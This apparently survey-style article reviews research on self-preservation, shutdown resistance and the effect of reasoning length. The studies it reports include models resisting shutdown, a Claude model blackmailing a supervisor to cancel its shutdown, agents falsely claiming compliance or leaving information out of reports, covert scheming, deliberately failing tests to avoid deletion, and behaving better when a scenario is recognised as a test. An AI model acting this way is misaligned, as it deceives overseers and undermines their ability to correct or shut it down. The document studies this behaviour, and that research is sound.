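### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on the models of 2026. A replication would need the same kind of shutdown questions, preferably reworded in case the originals were in newer models' training data. It would also need to test several reasoning lengths, with reasoning turned on at every length. Researchers would need to specify the questions and the comparison in advance, so that they could not pick the clearest trend afterwards.

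The nearest recent evidence comes from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which examines a different kind of choice, in which a model can put protecting a particular subject ahead of the wider consequences. The researchers gave each model the same 285 prompts, sampled four responses to each, and changed only the provider's effort setting. In several models, higher effort was associated with fewer choices that put the subject first, but there was no consistent relationship across all the models.

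In a separate experiment, they inserted reasoning that prioritized protection, and the models then put the subject first more often. So a particular line of reasoning could push the models towards a choice, even though giving them more room to reason did not reliably do so. If answers about shutdown work the same way, Sonnet 4's trend may depend less on how much it wrote than on what its extra reasoning was about, which was Sonnet 4 itself.

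## Stated self-preservation and behaviour when shutdown is at stake

Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers without reasoning and 47% with the largest reasoning budget. This drop would worry an operator mainly if it predicted what the model does when someone tries to switch it off.

### What a two-choice answer measures

The model could answer the unplugging question only by saying it was okay or not okay with the plan. With reasoning off, Sonnet 4 chose "okay" and wrote that a better system would serve the purpose it was designed for. With 16,384 reasoning tokens, it still wrote that being replaced by a better assistant would be the better outcome. But it also described a subtle reluctance that might not be genuine, and it chose "not okay" because that let it "honestly convey this intricate internal experience".

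Both responses in this example, from Gema and colleagues, favour the replacement. The longer one gives more detail, but the model had only two answers to choose from. "Not okay" covers everything from slight unease to determined resistance, so a model can switch answers by being more candid about its uncertainty, even if it would respond to a shutdown command in exactly the same way. A third option, such as "I have mixed feelings but would not resist", would separate unease from resistance.

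Perez and colleagues wrote their collection before reasoning models existed, and used it to compare models by size and training. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), they found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased the stated preference for avoiding shutdown. The same paper warns that a model's answer in favour of staying on does not show that it has a motive to preserve itself.

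Imitation is another possible source of such answers. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which show in their choices. It expects a gap between the two in language models because they learn from human text, which is full of inconsistency and strategic expression. Most human writing about death also expresses reluctance to die, and a longer answer leaves room for more of it. Even if an agent is only imitating a character with a survival instinct, it can still do damage if it has tools.

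### Asking for the same decision from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, test for self-preservation through a model's recommendations instead of asking how it feels. They give the model benchmark scores for two AI systems, one in use and a slightly better candidate to replace it, and ask whether to make the switch. The model answers once in the role of the current system and once as the candidate, with the same scores each time. The researchers count a self-preserving reversal if the model recommends keeping the current system when it plays that system but replacing it when it plays the candidate.

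More reasoning reduced these reversals. For gpt-oss-20b they fell from 69.8% of scenarios at low effort to 54.8% at medium and 37.9% at high. Turning off reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised them from 41.6% to 85.6%. Sonnet 4 showed the opposite trend, but on a different task. Here, the model has benchmark scores to check.

Part of this improvement could be due to randomness. A model that chose at random each time would produce the self-preserving reversal in 25% of scenarios, so noisier answers at high effort would also lower the rate from 69.8%. But random choices would equally often produce the opposite reversal, in which the model argues against its own role both times. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which had a self-preserving rate of 33.2%, produced the opposite reversal in only 1.0% of scenarios and recommended the better system in both roles in 63.3%, so its low rate was not due to noise. The same breakdown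 for gpt-oss-20b at high effort would show whether noise contributed to its improvement.

The wording of the prompt affected the rate of self-preserving reversals about as much as reasoning did. The researchers tested this by adding single sentences to the prompts of two Qwen3-30B models, one trained to reason and one not.

| Added to the prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
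| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The model is honest, helpful and harmless | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's utility above personal interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

An instruction to accept replacement lowered the first model's rate by 44.5 points, slightly more than the 43.4-point gap between the two models. The reasoning model's rate had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, so its smaller changes may be due to chance.

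A low rate does not guarantee good judgement either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%, but in a version with real benchmark results it often agreed to be replaced by weaker systems. In every version, the model only gives advice, and nothing happens to it whichever answer it gives.

### What models do when they can resist

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models maths problems to solve with computer tools. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

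A prompt telling the models to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the prompt added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt also explained how to let the shutdown happen. This makes a survival drive a poor explanation for most of the original result, in which models with an unfinished task and an ambiguous instruction mostly continued the task.

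In its answers to the Survival Instinct questions, o3 accepted shutdown 72% to 76% of the time. In Palisade's tests, it resisted shutdown at least 88% of the time under one prompt and 2% of the time under another. Someone who knew only its answers would not have predicted either rate.

Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, gave models a stronger reason to resist shutdown. In its best-known scenario, a Claude model with access to a fictional company's email learned that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Rules in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

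More recent results vary widely between models. *SurvAIval* tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an agent to decide on its own shutdown, replacement, retraining or access. In 26.4% of episodes, the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. In a set of 12 scenarios, replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode cut the share of episodes in which an agent's resistance blocked the outcome, from 24% to 12%.

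These experiments varied the threat, the instructions and the model, but not how long a given model reasoned. They show that behaviour depends strongly on circumstances, but do not show whether it also depends on reasoning length.

### When statements, reasoning and actions disagree

*SurvAIval* also compared what each agent told the person with what it did. The two matched in only 43% of the 1,831 episodes with self-preservation. In 35%, the agent promised to take the required step but never did, and in another 9% it falsely said it had taken the step. In the remaining 13%, it took the expected step but altered the content, for example by leaving important information out of a report. A person reading only the conversation would have mistaken many of these episodes for compliance.

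The opposite mismatch also occurred. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, mostly objected openly, but the outcome still went ahead in most of those cases. Kimi K3's trace contained a decision to comply in 43 of its 67 episodes with self-preservation. A two-choice question would be misleading here because the model states a reservation and then does what the person needs.

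In 35 of 79 such episodes, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning trace was mainly about its own survival, but the model told the person so in only 17 of those 35. Reading the trace therefore shows reasoning about survival that the model's stated reasons left out, but the trace may also misrepresent what drove the action.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between reasoning and action directly. They tested five models across 400 scenarios for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that conflicts with what the user wants. Each scenario has an ordinary task that the agent can complete honestly. The researchers added or removed a long-term goal, pressure such as a threat of replacement, hints about how to pursue the goal, and monitoring.

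A long-term goal had the largest effect on whether agents schemed. Without a goal, pressure or hints, the scheming rate was 22% to 32%, depending on the model. With a goal, it was 74% to 81% in the four models for which the paper gives exact figures. Pressure alone added only 2 to 8 percentage points, but it produced the widest gap between reasoning and action, because agents often wrote about scheming and then did not do it. With detailed hints, the share of runs with scheming in the reasoning but not in the actions fell below 1% in two Qwen3 models, but was still 13% for o4-mini, 18% for o1 and 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some runs, agents acted covertly with nothing in their written reasoning to explain it.

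The rates need some caution, partly because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it, which raises all of them. The automated monitor that detected scheming was also weakly validated. On 250 runs that people had labelled, Ruan and colleagues report accuracy and precision of 83.03% and recall of 100%. With that recall, accuracy and precision can both be 83.03% only if the monitor flagged every run, including the 17% that people considered innocent. The validation therefore gives no evidence that the monitor can recognise an innocent run, and false alarms in the reasoning would make the gap look wider than it is.

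SchemeArena did not vary reasoning length, but its results suggest a problem that could arise in experiments that do. If longer traces contain more passages about scheming while actions stay the same, danger would appear to grow in a study of traces but not in a study of actions.

### Why conduct is also hard to score

A single measured rate of behaviour can combine a model's willingness, skill and caution, even though actions seem to be more reliable evidence than answers. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of the game Among Us in Minecraft. Two of the eight players are secretly imposters, who win by eliminating enough of the others without being voted out or by lasting until the match's step limit. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini as the imposter at its original effort setting and again at high effort, against the same twelve opposing models.

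At high effort, the model's win rate fell from 58% to 21% (5 of 24 matches), but it was still trying to deceive. Its plans showed it repeatedly postponing an attack until no witness was near, while the other players finished their tasks and won. Three of its five wins came from reaching the step limit. Its win rate fell because it had become too cautious to deceive well, so using wins to measure deceptiveness would wrongly suggest that reasoning had made it more honest. Ahn and colleagues call the result exploratory, and it comes from one model in a game that assigned it the deceiver's role.

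The same caution could distort shutdown tests in either direction. Hesitation counts as resistance in scenarios where the agent must carry out the shutdown itself, but as compliance in those where the shutdown goes ahead unless the agent interferes. *SurvAIval* includes both kinds. When the agent had to act, 82% of the cases of self-preservation blocked the outcome, compared with fewer than half when the outcome would happen by default. If longer reasoning makes a model hesitate more, its measured resistance could rise in the first kind of scenario and fall in the second, even if its attitude to shutdown stays the same.

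Some hesitation is also reasonable. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person in 43% of its cases. The researchers count this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, but many operators would want an agent to ask before deleting itself.

Even when an agent really does resist shutdown, it may not be trying to survive. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory preserved itself in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held a clinic's only copy of some notes. Agents also protected an ordinary tool from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves. Other comparisons do suggest self-interest. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences.

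### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a shutdown scenario as a test may behave better than it would if it believed the scenario was real, and a longer reasoning trace gives it more opportunity to recognise the test. *SurvAIval* recounts that in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the events were real and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was being tested.

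Differences this large could produce a false benefit from reasoning. Imagine that a model recognises the test in 20% of short traces and 60% of long ones, and that Opus 4's two rates apply at both lengths:

short traces: 0.2 × 6.5% + 0.8 × 55.1% = 45.4%

long traces: 0.6 × 6.5% + 0.4 × 55.1% = 25.9%

In actual use, where there is no test to recognise, the model would blackmail people 55.1% of the time at either reasoning length, even though blackmail appears to fall by almost half in the test.

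Reasoning models seem to mention tests more often. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of three models on 240 prompts, after telling the models that they were helping a real user. The reasoning versions identified the situation as an evaluation more often, by 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points. Because the versions differ in training as well as in how much they write, the gap does not measure the effect of extra length on a single model.

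Longer reasoning may also increase how often a model writes down a suspicion that it is being tested more than how often it forms one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Aranguri, who could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by how likely a model was to produce a sentence about being tested. The difference was present before the model had written any reasoning, which suggests that it comes mostly from the prompt.

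How often models mention a test varies too much for any general correction to work. In *SurvAIval*, reasoning traces described the episode as a probable test in 95% of cases for Kimi K3, 98% for Qwen3.8-27B and 5% for gpt-oss-120b. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) used a different task and found that 11 of 15 models mentioned a test less than 5% of the time in every condition.

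Recognising an evaluation does not reliably improve behaviour either. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of episodes, and telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. This drop is far smaller than the difference in Anthropic's study, which sorted samples by what the model had written. A model inclined to blackmail might also be more likely to write that the situation was real, so the sorting may exaggerate the effect of recognition. The models and scenarios also differ between the studies.

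When Migliarini and colleagues added "This is an evaluation", self-preserving reversals fell from 33.2% to 19.7% in their Qwen3-30B reasoning model, but did not fall in the version without reasoning. They also altered the internal activity associated with recognising tests in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Encouraging recognition reduced reversals from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing it left them almost unchanged at 56.2%. Recognising a test can therefore change a model's answer, but it probably wasn't lowering the Nemotron model's measured bias much before the intervention, since that model seldom mentioned tests.

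### Asking and observing the same model

A study could separate these possibilities by giving one model both questions and action scenarios at the same reasoning lengths. Reasoning would stay on throughout. The researchers would record the tokens used in each part, because a setting that doubles the length of an answer may barely change how long an agent reasons before each action. Questions and scenarios should run in separate conversations, so that the model's statements about shutdown cannot influence its actions in the scenarios.

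The questions need the third option described earlier, and the set needs a question that asks the model to predict whether it would let the shutdown proceed in the exact scenario being tested. Researchers could then compare the prediction with what the model does in that scenario. They could also make some answers take effect. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) does this for ordinary work by requiring models to perform the tasks they choose. In a shutdown study, choosing "not okay" could keep a simulated agent running, with a stated downside for the user.

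The action scenarios should include both kinds of default, with clear instructions about shutdown and its priority over the task. Each also needs a twin in which the agent must shut down an ordinary tool instead of itself. If S is the rate of resistance when the agent's own operation is at stake and T is the rate for the tool, then:

change specific to the agent = (S_long − S_short) − (T_long − T_short)

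If S rises from 20% to 35% with longer reasoning while T rises from 10% to 22%, only 3 points of the 15-point rise in S are specific to the agent. The other 12 would reflect a general reluctance to switch things off.

To deal with test recognition, researchers could tell the model that it is being evaluated in a random subset of scenarios at each reasoning length. If this statement changes behaviour more at one length than another, recognition is affecting the comparison. Discarding every trace that mentions a test would not work, because it would remove more of the long traces and leave an unrepresentative sample.

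The results could then form several patterns.

| Stated acceptance with longer reasoning | Agent-specific resistance with longer reasoning | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | The model expresses more reluctance or uncertainty but behaves the same |
| Falls | Rises | Longer reasoning strengthens self-preservation in both words and conduct |
| Unchanged or rises | Rises | The questions miss a growing risk |
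| Falls | Falls | The model voices more reluctance but complies more, or recognises the scenarios as tests |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Length has little effect over the range tested, provided that token counts did rise |

The first pattern would make Sonnet 4's result least worrying, but it is also the easiest to get by accident, because a small study can miss a change in behaviour. Detecting a rise in resistance from 26% to 36% with 80% probability takes about 330 episodes at each length, and comparing that rise with the tool scenarios would roughly double the number. Most models in *SurvAIval* went through the 142 scenarios twice, which gives at most 284 episodes at a single setting.

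## The "Hot Mess" study: separating length from difficulty

If a model accepts being switched off less often after longer reasoning, its preference may have changed, or its answers may have become less consistent. Researchers can tell these apart by asking each question many times. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) collected at least 30 responses per question and measured how much of each model's error came from inconsistency. That share was higher where models had reasoned for longer without being asked to. But when the researchers requested more reasoning, the share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

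### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

A model that gets a question wrong may give the same wrong answer every time, or it may give different answers on different attempts. Hägele and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, with both added up over a group of questions:

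error-incoherence = total variance / total error

It runs from 0%, when every mistake is consistent, to 100%, when none is.

The squared-error version is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and write an answer of A as (1, 0) and an answer of B as (0, 1). A model that answers A 90% of the time has an average answer of (0.9, 0.1), so:

bias² = (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.02

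variance = 0.9 × (0.1² + 0.1²) + 0.1 × (0.9² + 0.9²) = 0.18

Variance makes up 0.18 of a total error of 0.20, which is 90%.

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 90% |

The most accurate model has the highest error-incoherence, so a high score does not mean that a model makes many mistakes. When a model chooses only between the right answer and one wrong answer, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. If p is the accuracy, the variance is 2p(1 − p) and the error is 2(1 − p), and dividing the variance by the error gives p.

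Two models can have the same accuracy on a set of questions but very different error-incoherence. Suppose one model answers seven of ten questions correctly every time and always gives the same wrong answers to the other three. Its accuracy is 70% and its error-incoherence is 0%. A second model answers each of the ten questions correctly on 70% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer to that question on the other 30%. Its accuracy is also 70%, but its error-incoherence is 70%.

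The study's main results for multiple-choice questions use a version of its measure based on the logarithms of probabilities. Hägele and colleagues found the same general trends with both versions, but the percentages can't be compared directly. When a model gives a single answer, the logarithmic version assigns every other option a probability of about one in a trillion, so a wrong answer counts as an enormous error. An even split between A and B then scores about 95% instead of 50%.

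### Models and tasks

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included doctoral-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes a fault in real software. For the programming tasks, they recorded which of the software's tests passed on each of 30 runs. They also used questions from Perez and colleagues' collection, the source of the Survival Instinct set.

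In the science test, the commercial models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one, so a model could express doubt consistently by giving two options 50% each in every response. The researchers collected the 30 responses to each question by placing ten different sets of worked examples before it and sampling three responses with each set. Some of the variance therefore comes from differences between the sets of examples.

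A separate experiment used very small models trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps. The researchers set that number, so difficulty could not determine it. But these models did not write reasoning, and the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at one problem. The result usefully illustrates how errors accumulate, but it is weak evidence about reasoning traces.

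### Three ways of comparing long and short reasoning

Hägele and colleagues first sorted the questions by the average length of a model's responses and divided them into equal groups. Groups with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence in all the main tasks. They also had lower accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that sorting by length also sorts by difficulty. The earlier example of clear and ambiguous prompts has the same confound.

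Average reasoning length depends partly on the question, since models from different companies tended to reason longest on the same questions. GPQA's human-assigned difficulty labels were a poor guide to length, as average lengths were similar across the three hardest categories. Models evidently don't reason longer for exactly the same reasons that people find a question hard.

To control for difficulty, the "Hot Mess" study then split each question's responses at their median length. On GPQA, the longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. The same was true on SWE-bench when the study split the runs by the number of actions the agent took.

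Error-incoherence can rise in two ways while average accuracy stays about the same, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would miss both. The longer responses may have been right more often on some questions that the shorter ones usually got wrong, and wrong more often on others, which would resemble the two models with 70% accuracy above. Or they may have been wrong just as often but with more varied wrong answers. If the right answer is A, a model that always answers B has an error-incoherence of 0%, while one that splits its answers evenly between B and C has an error-incoherence of 25%, though both are always wrong.

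Each half contains only about 15 responses per question, fewer than the 30 the researchers found they needed for stable estimates. This shouldn't favour either half, because they are the same size. The varying worked examples are a more serious problem. If some sets of examples lead a model to reason for longer, responses to those sets will collect in the longer half, and the comparison will partly reflect differences between prompts. Sampling 30 responses with a single set of examples would avoid this.

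Finally, the researchers varied the requested amount of reasoning, using low, medium and high effort for the OpenAI models and budgets from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Requesting more reasoning improved accuracy on GPQA. It also slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

| Comparison | Error-incoherence with longer reasoning | Controls for question difficulty? | Explanations that remain |
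|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with longer and shorter average responses | Higher | No | Harder questions produce both longer reasoning and less consistent errors |
| Longer and shorter responses to the same question | Much higher | Yes | Early doubt or mistakes lengthen a response; worked examples differ |
| Larger and smaller requests | Slightly lower, except in Sonnet 4 | Yes | The request changes something besides length |

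As with o1, requesting more reasoning had the opposite association from naturally long responses at a fixed setting. The paper's abstract states that failures become more incoherent the longer models spend reasoning. This is accurate for natural length, but the budget results mostly contradict the inference that operators should avoid raising the budget.

Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help because they allow more backtracking and correction, but they could not confirm this. Providers do not disclose how their budgets work. In the open Qwen3 models, they looked for signs of correction by counting how often "Wait" appeared relative to trace length. The word's frequency had no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU, error-incoherence was higher when "Wait" appeared more often.

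Averaging separate attempts had a clearer effect. When "Hot Mess" combined up to 32 o4-mini responses to each GPQA question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of responses, while bias stayed the same. Extra computation can therefore make a model more consistent when it is used for independent attempts, but averaging can't undo an action that an agent has already taken.

### Results for questions about shutdown

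The safety results have only the weakest of these controls. Hägele and colleagues show the median split for GPQA and SWE-bench and the budget comparison for GPQA, but they show neither for the safety questions. The safety results compare questions that received longer reasoning on average with questions that received shorter reasoning.

In the multiple-choice format, error-incoherence rose with average length on the Survival Instinct questions. The paper's appendix reports the same trend, with more noise, for other question sets, but it leaves out sets that showed no noticeable trend. The agreement among the reported sets is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

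As an example, the paper shows Sonnet 4's answers to a question about being disconnected, which changed with almost every sample. The researchers chose this question because it had one of the highest variances in the data, so it is not typical. The format may also exaggerate the inconsistency. Sonnet 4 could give probabilities on the science questions, but here it had to choose an option, so a model with the same mild reservation on every attempt might pick "okay" half the time and "not okay" the other half.

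The researchers also removed the answer options and let the models answer in their own words. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far the 30 answers to a question lay from their average. This spread generally increased with reasoning length, with a few exceptions among the question sets, all of which are shown in the appendix. But the spread can widen even if the model's position stays the same. For example, two answers that both accept shutdown can differ because one discusses users and the other consciousness. Questions that lead to longer reasoning may also lead to answers on a wider range of subjects.

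These results make it more plausible that Sonnet 4's acceptance rate fell partly because of inconsistency in the study by Gema and colleagues. They can't settle this, because the rate fell as the budget grew on a fixed set of questions. Hägele and colleagues have released their data, and 30 responses per question are enough for a rough median split. Someone could compare error-incoherence and acceptance of shutdown between the two halves without running the models again.

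### Whether inconsistency comes from the model or the question

Even the median split may reflect the questions more than the models. A long argument may be able to support three or four of the options convincingly, compared with only one or two for a short argument. Anyone who argued at length would then give more varied answers, even if long reasoning did not make them less reliable.

Suppose a chemistry question has an obvious answer, B, that follows from a familiar rule. A model that applies the rule and stops will choose B. A model that reasons for longer might consider whether the rule has an exception, whether the temperature matters or whether the wording implies something unusual, and it could reasonably end at A, B or D depending on which it pursues. The shorter responses agree with one another because there is only one quick way to reach an answer.

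This explanation predicts that different models should show similar gaps on the same questions, and the evidence for that is mixed. When "Hot Mess" sorted GPQA questions by length, error-incoherence was almost identical across Qwen3 models of different sizes, even though the larger ones were more accurate. This fits the prediction, but the slope differed between model families, which suggests that the model matters too. Neither result comes from the median split, where the comparison would be more informative.

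A direct test would measure how many answers to each question people can plausibly defend. Researchers could commission the best short and long arguments for every option, then ask people who don't know the right answer which ones are plausible. If long responses were more varied only on questions where long arguments made more options plausible, the objection would be correct. If they were also more varied on questions with one defensible answer at any length, something about the model's reasoning would have to explain the extra variation.

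The distinction may not matter much to an operator, since an inconsistent agent is hard to rely on whatever the cause. It does matter for the claim that longer reasoning makes models incoherent, and especially for extending that claim to safety, because many safety prompts have several defensible readings. A model that answers a question about mixing cleaning products quickly may assume an ordinary household user, while one that reasons for longer may consider a worried parent, a poisoner and a novelist, and settle on any of them.

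### When mistakes make a response longer

A response may also be long because the model made an early error. The median split would place it in the longer half even if the added reasoning did no harm. This is reverse causation, since the error produces the length.

If responses were long mainly because of mistakes that the model never corrected, the longer half should have been clearly less accurate, but the two halves had similar accuracy. Early uncertainty fits the results better. A model that begins uncertain might reason for longer and end with a less predictable answer, which would hurt it on questions where its first idea was right and help it where that idea was wrong. Length would then be a sign of uncertainty, which cutting the response short would not remove.

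Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence on mistakes. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the approaches that the model had abandoned. The share of steps in abandoned approaches predicted wrong answers in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. Length was a less consistent predictor. How early the first abandoned step came made little or no difference.

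Their editing experiment used traces with wrong answers. They cut each trace off after an abandoned approach and had the model continue from that point eight times. In other versions, they first deleted the abandoned approach or replaced it with a short summary.

| Model and approach edited | Approach kept | Replaced with summary | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first abandoned approach | 20.9% right | 28.1% | 29.4% |
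| DeepSeek-R1, last abandoned approach | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first abandoned approach | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last abandoned approach | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

The summaries help separate the effect of the failed idea from the effect of the number of tokens spent on it. For R1, a summary worked almost as well as deletion, so most of the harm came from the detailed text. For GPT-oss-120B's first abandoned approach, a summary barely helped, even though it also shortened the trace, so most of the harm there seems to have come from mentioning the failed idea at all.

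In these traces, a mistake both lengthens the reasoning and makes later steps worse. Length and error would therefore rise together, and a token limit would help only if it kept the model from pursuing bad approaches. These results concern accuracy. A safety equivalent might be a model that considers a plan to comply, rejects it, and then gradually returns to it.

An experiment could hold early mistakes constant by generating many continuations from the same opening. Researchers would save the first few hundred tokens of a trace, let the model complete it 30 times, and compare the longer completions with the shorter ones. If the longer completions still varied more, the opening could not explain the difference. But a later mistake could still explain it, so the researchers would need to repeat the comparison from several points in the trace.

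### The objection to the word "incoherence"

In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is one whose actions serve no consistent purpose. Error-incoherence measures only whether a model's mistakes differ between attempts. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a LessWrong post, accuses the paper and its publicity of switching between these meanings. It points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost wholly incoherent, although it hardly ever errs and might pursue its goals very effectively.

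The word "incoherent" matters because Hägele and colleagues draw conclusions about future AI from the study. In a blog post accompanying the paper, they suggest that failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. A reader who takes "incoherent" in its ordinary sense might conclude that advanced models will be too disorganised to carry out a harmful plan, but the measurements don't establish this.

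One of the researchers replied that the term had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. He or she also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligent AI. Another of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post and described revisions that made the narrower meaning explicit. The paper now uses "error-incoherence".

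Sohl-Dickstein defended the substance, arguing that a model whose unintended behaviour varies between attempts is less likely to pursue the wrong goal persistently. That is reasonable for behaviour that requires many copies of a model, or one copy over a long period, to keep working towards the same end. But it is little reassurance about harms that take a single action. For example, a model that deletes a customer's records on 10% of attempts has high error-incoherence, but one deletion is enough to harm the customer.

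He also called the relationship between task length and error-incoherence "extremely robust". The correlation is robust, since it appeared in different models and tasks and survived the median split. But the budget results mostly went the other way, so the description doesn't hold for the effect of asking a model to reason for longer.

Another LessWrong post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that error-incoherence is a single number for inconsistent errors with at least three causes, each with its own remedy. If so, two models with the same score could need quite different fixes.

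### What accuracy research adds about difficulty

Feng and colleagues checked whether their result held at each level of difficulty as well as within each question. They used 50 competition problems from each of six human-assigned difficulty levels. The pattern varied by level, which averaging over all levels would obscure. Shorter traces were most consistently associated with correct answers at the three hardest levels. On easier problems the results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces.

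*To Think or Not to Think* defines difficulty by how often the model succeeds. On questions that Qwen3 models solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked when a response was about as long as the model's average correct response, or slightly shorter, and was lower for much shorter or longer responses. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference.

Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because length can make almost no difference on questions that a model solves 98% or 2% of the time. A flat line on such questions therefore does not show that length is harmless.

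Defining difficulty by success rate can also make the argument circular. If long reasoning causes a model to fail a question, the low success rate will put that question in the hard group, and difficulty will appear to have caused the failure. Su and colleagues used a second model to address this problem. They looked only at competition problems that one small model answered correctly in all ten attempts. The first model averaged 1,691 tokens on problems that the second model also always solved, and 2,833 on problems that the second model did not always solve.

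The first model answered every problem in both groups correctly, but it wrote more on the problems that independent evidence suggested were harder. Wrong final answers therefore could not have caused the extra length. The model may still have made and corrected errors along the way, but the result supports the assumption that difficulty itself lengthens reasoning.

### Measuring difficulty in safety prompts

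The mathematics studies can measure difficulty by counting right answers, but a safety prompt may be difficult for several reasons. The user's purpose may be ambiguous, as with the cleaning products. Two instructions may conflict, as when an operator tells an agent to finish a task and a user tells it to shut down. A harmful purpose may be hidden across several parts of a long text, or the request may lie close to the boundary of what the policy allows. These reasons can affect length differently, which a single difficulty score might hide.

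The best approach is to control difficulty through the prompts. Researchers could write each request in three versions: with an innocent purpose, a harmful purpose, and no stated purpose. For conflicting instructions, they could include versions with no conflict, a conflict with a clear order of priority, and a conflict without one. The versions should have about the same number of words, because a longer prompt may produce a longer trace for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

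People can check whether the versions work as intended. Several of them would decide how the model ought to respond without seeing any of its responses, and how much they disagreed would measure ambiguity. They would also have to rate difficulty before reading a trace, since a long trace makes a question look hard. As with the GPQA labels, these ratings need to be treated with caution, because prompts that people find easy may still be difficult for a model.

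Other models can provide a second measure. If ten models outside the study split evenly over whether to refuse a prompt, it is probably a borderline case. The tested model's own refusal rate is more relevant, but using it risks the circular argument above. Researchers who use it should sample one batch of responses to classify the prompts and a fresh batch to compare lengths.

With difficulty measured separately, they can compare long and short traces within each level and then average the differences:

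adjusted difference = sum over levels of [share of prompts at that level × (unsafe rate of long traces − unsafe rate of short traces)]

This is called stratification, and it removes only the differences between levels. Suppose half the prompts in the "ambiguous" level produce unsafe responses 20% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, regardless of trace length. If the riskier prompts account for three quarters of the long traces and one quarter of the short ones, the unsafe rate will be 35% for long traces and 25% for short ones, a gap of 10 points even though length has no effect.

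Comparing responses to the same prompt holds difficulty constant. The difficulty measure is still useful for showing where an effect occurs. If longer responses are less safe only on prompts with conflicting instructions, an operator could fix the instructions without changing the reasoning budget.

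## Google DeepMind's honesty study: whether the written reasoning drives the answer

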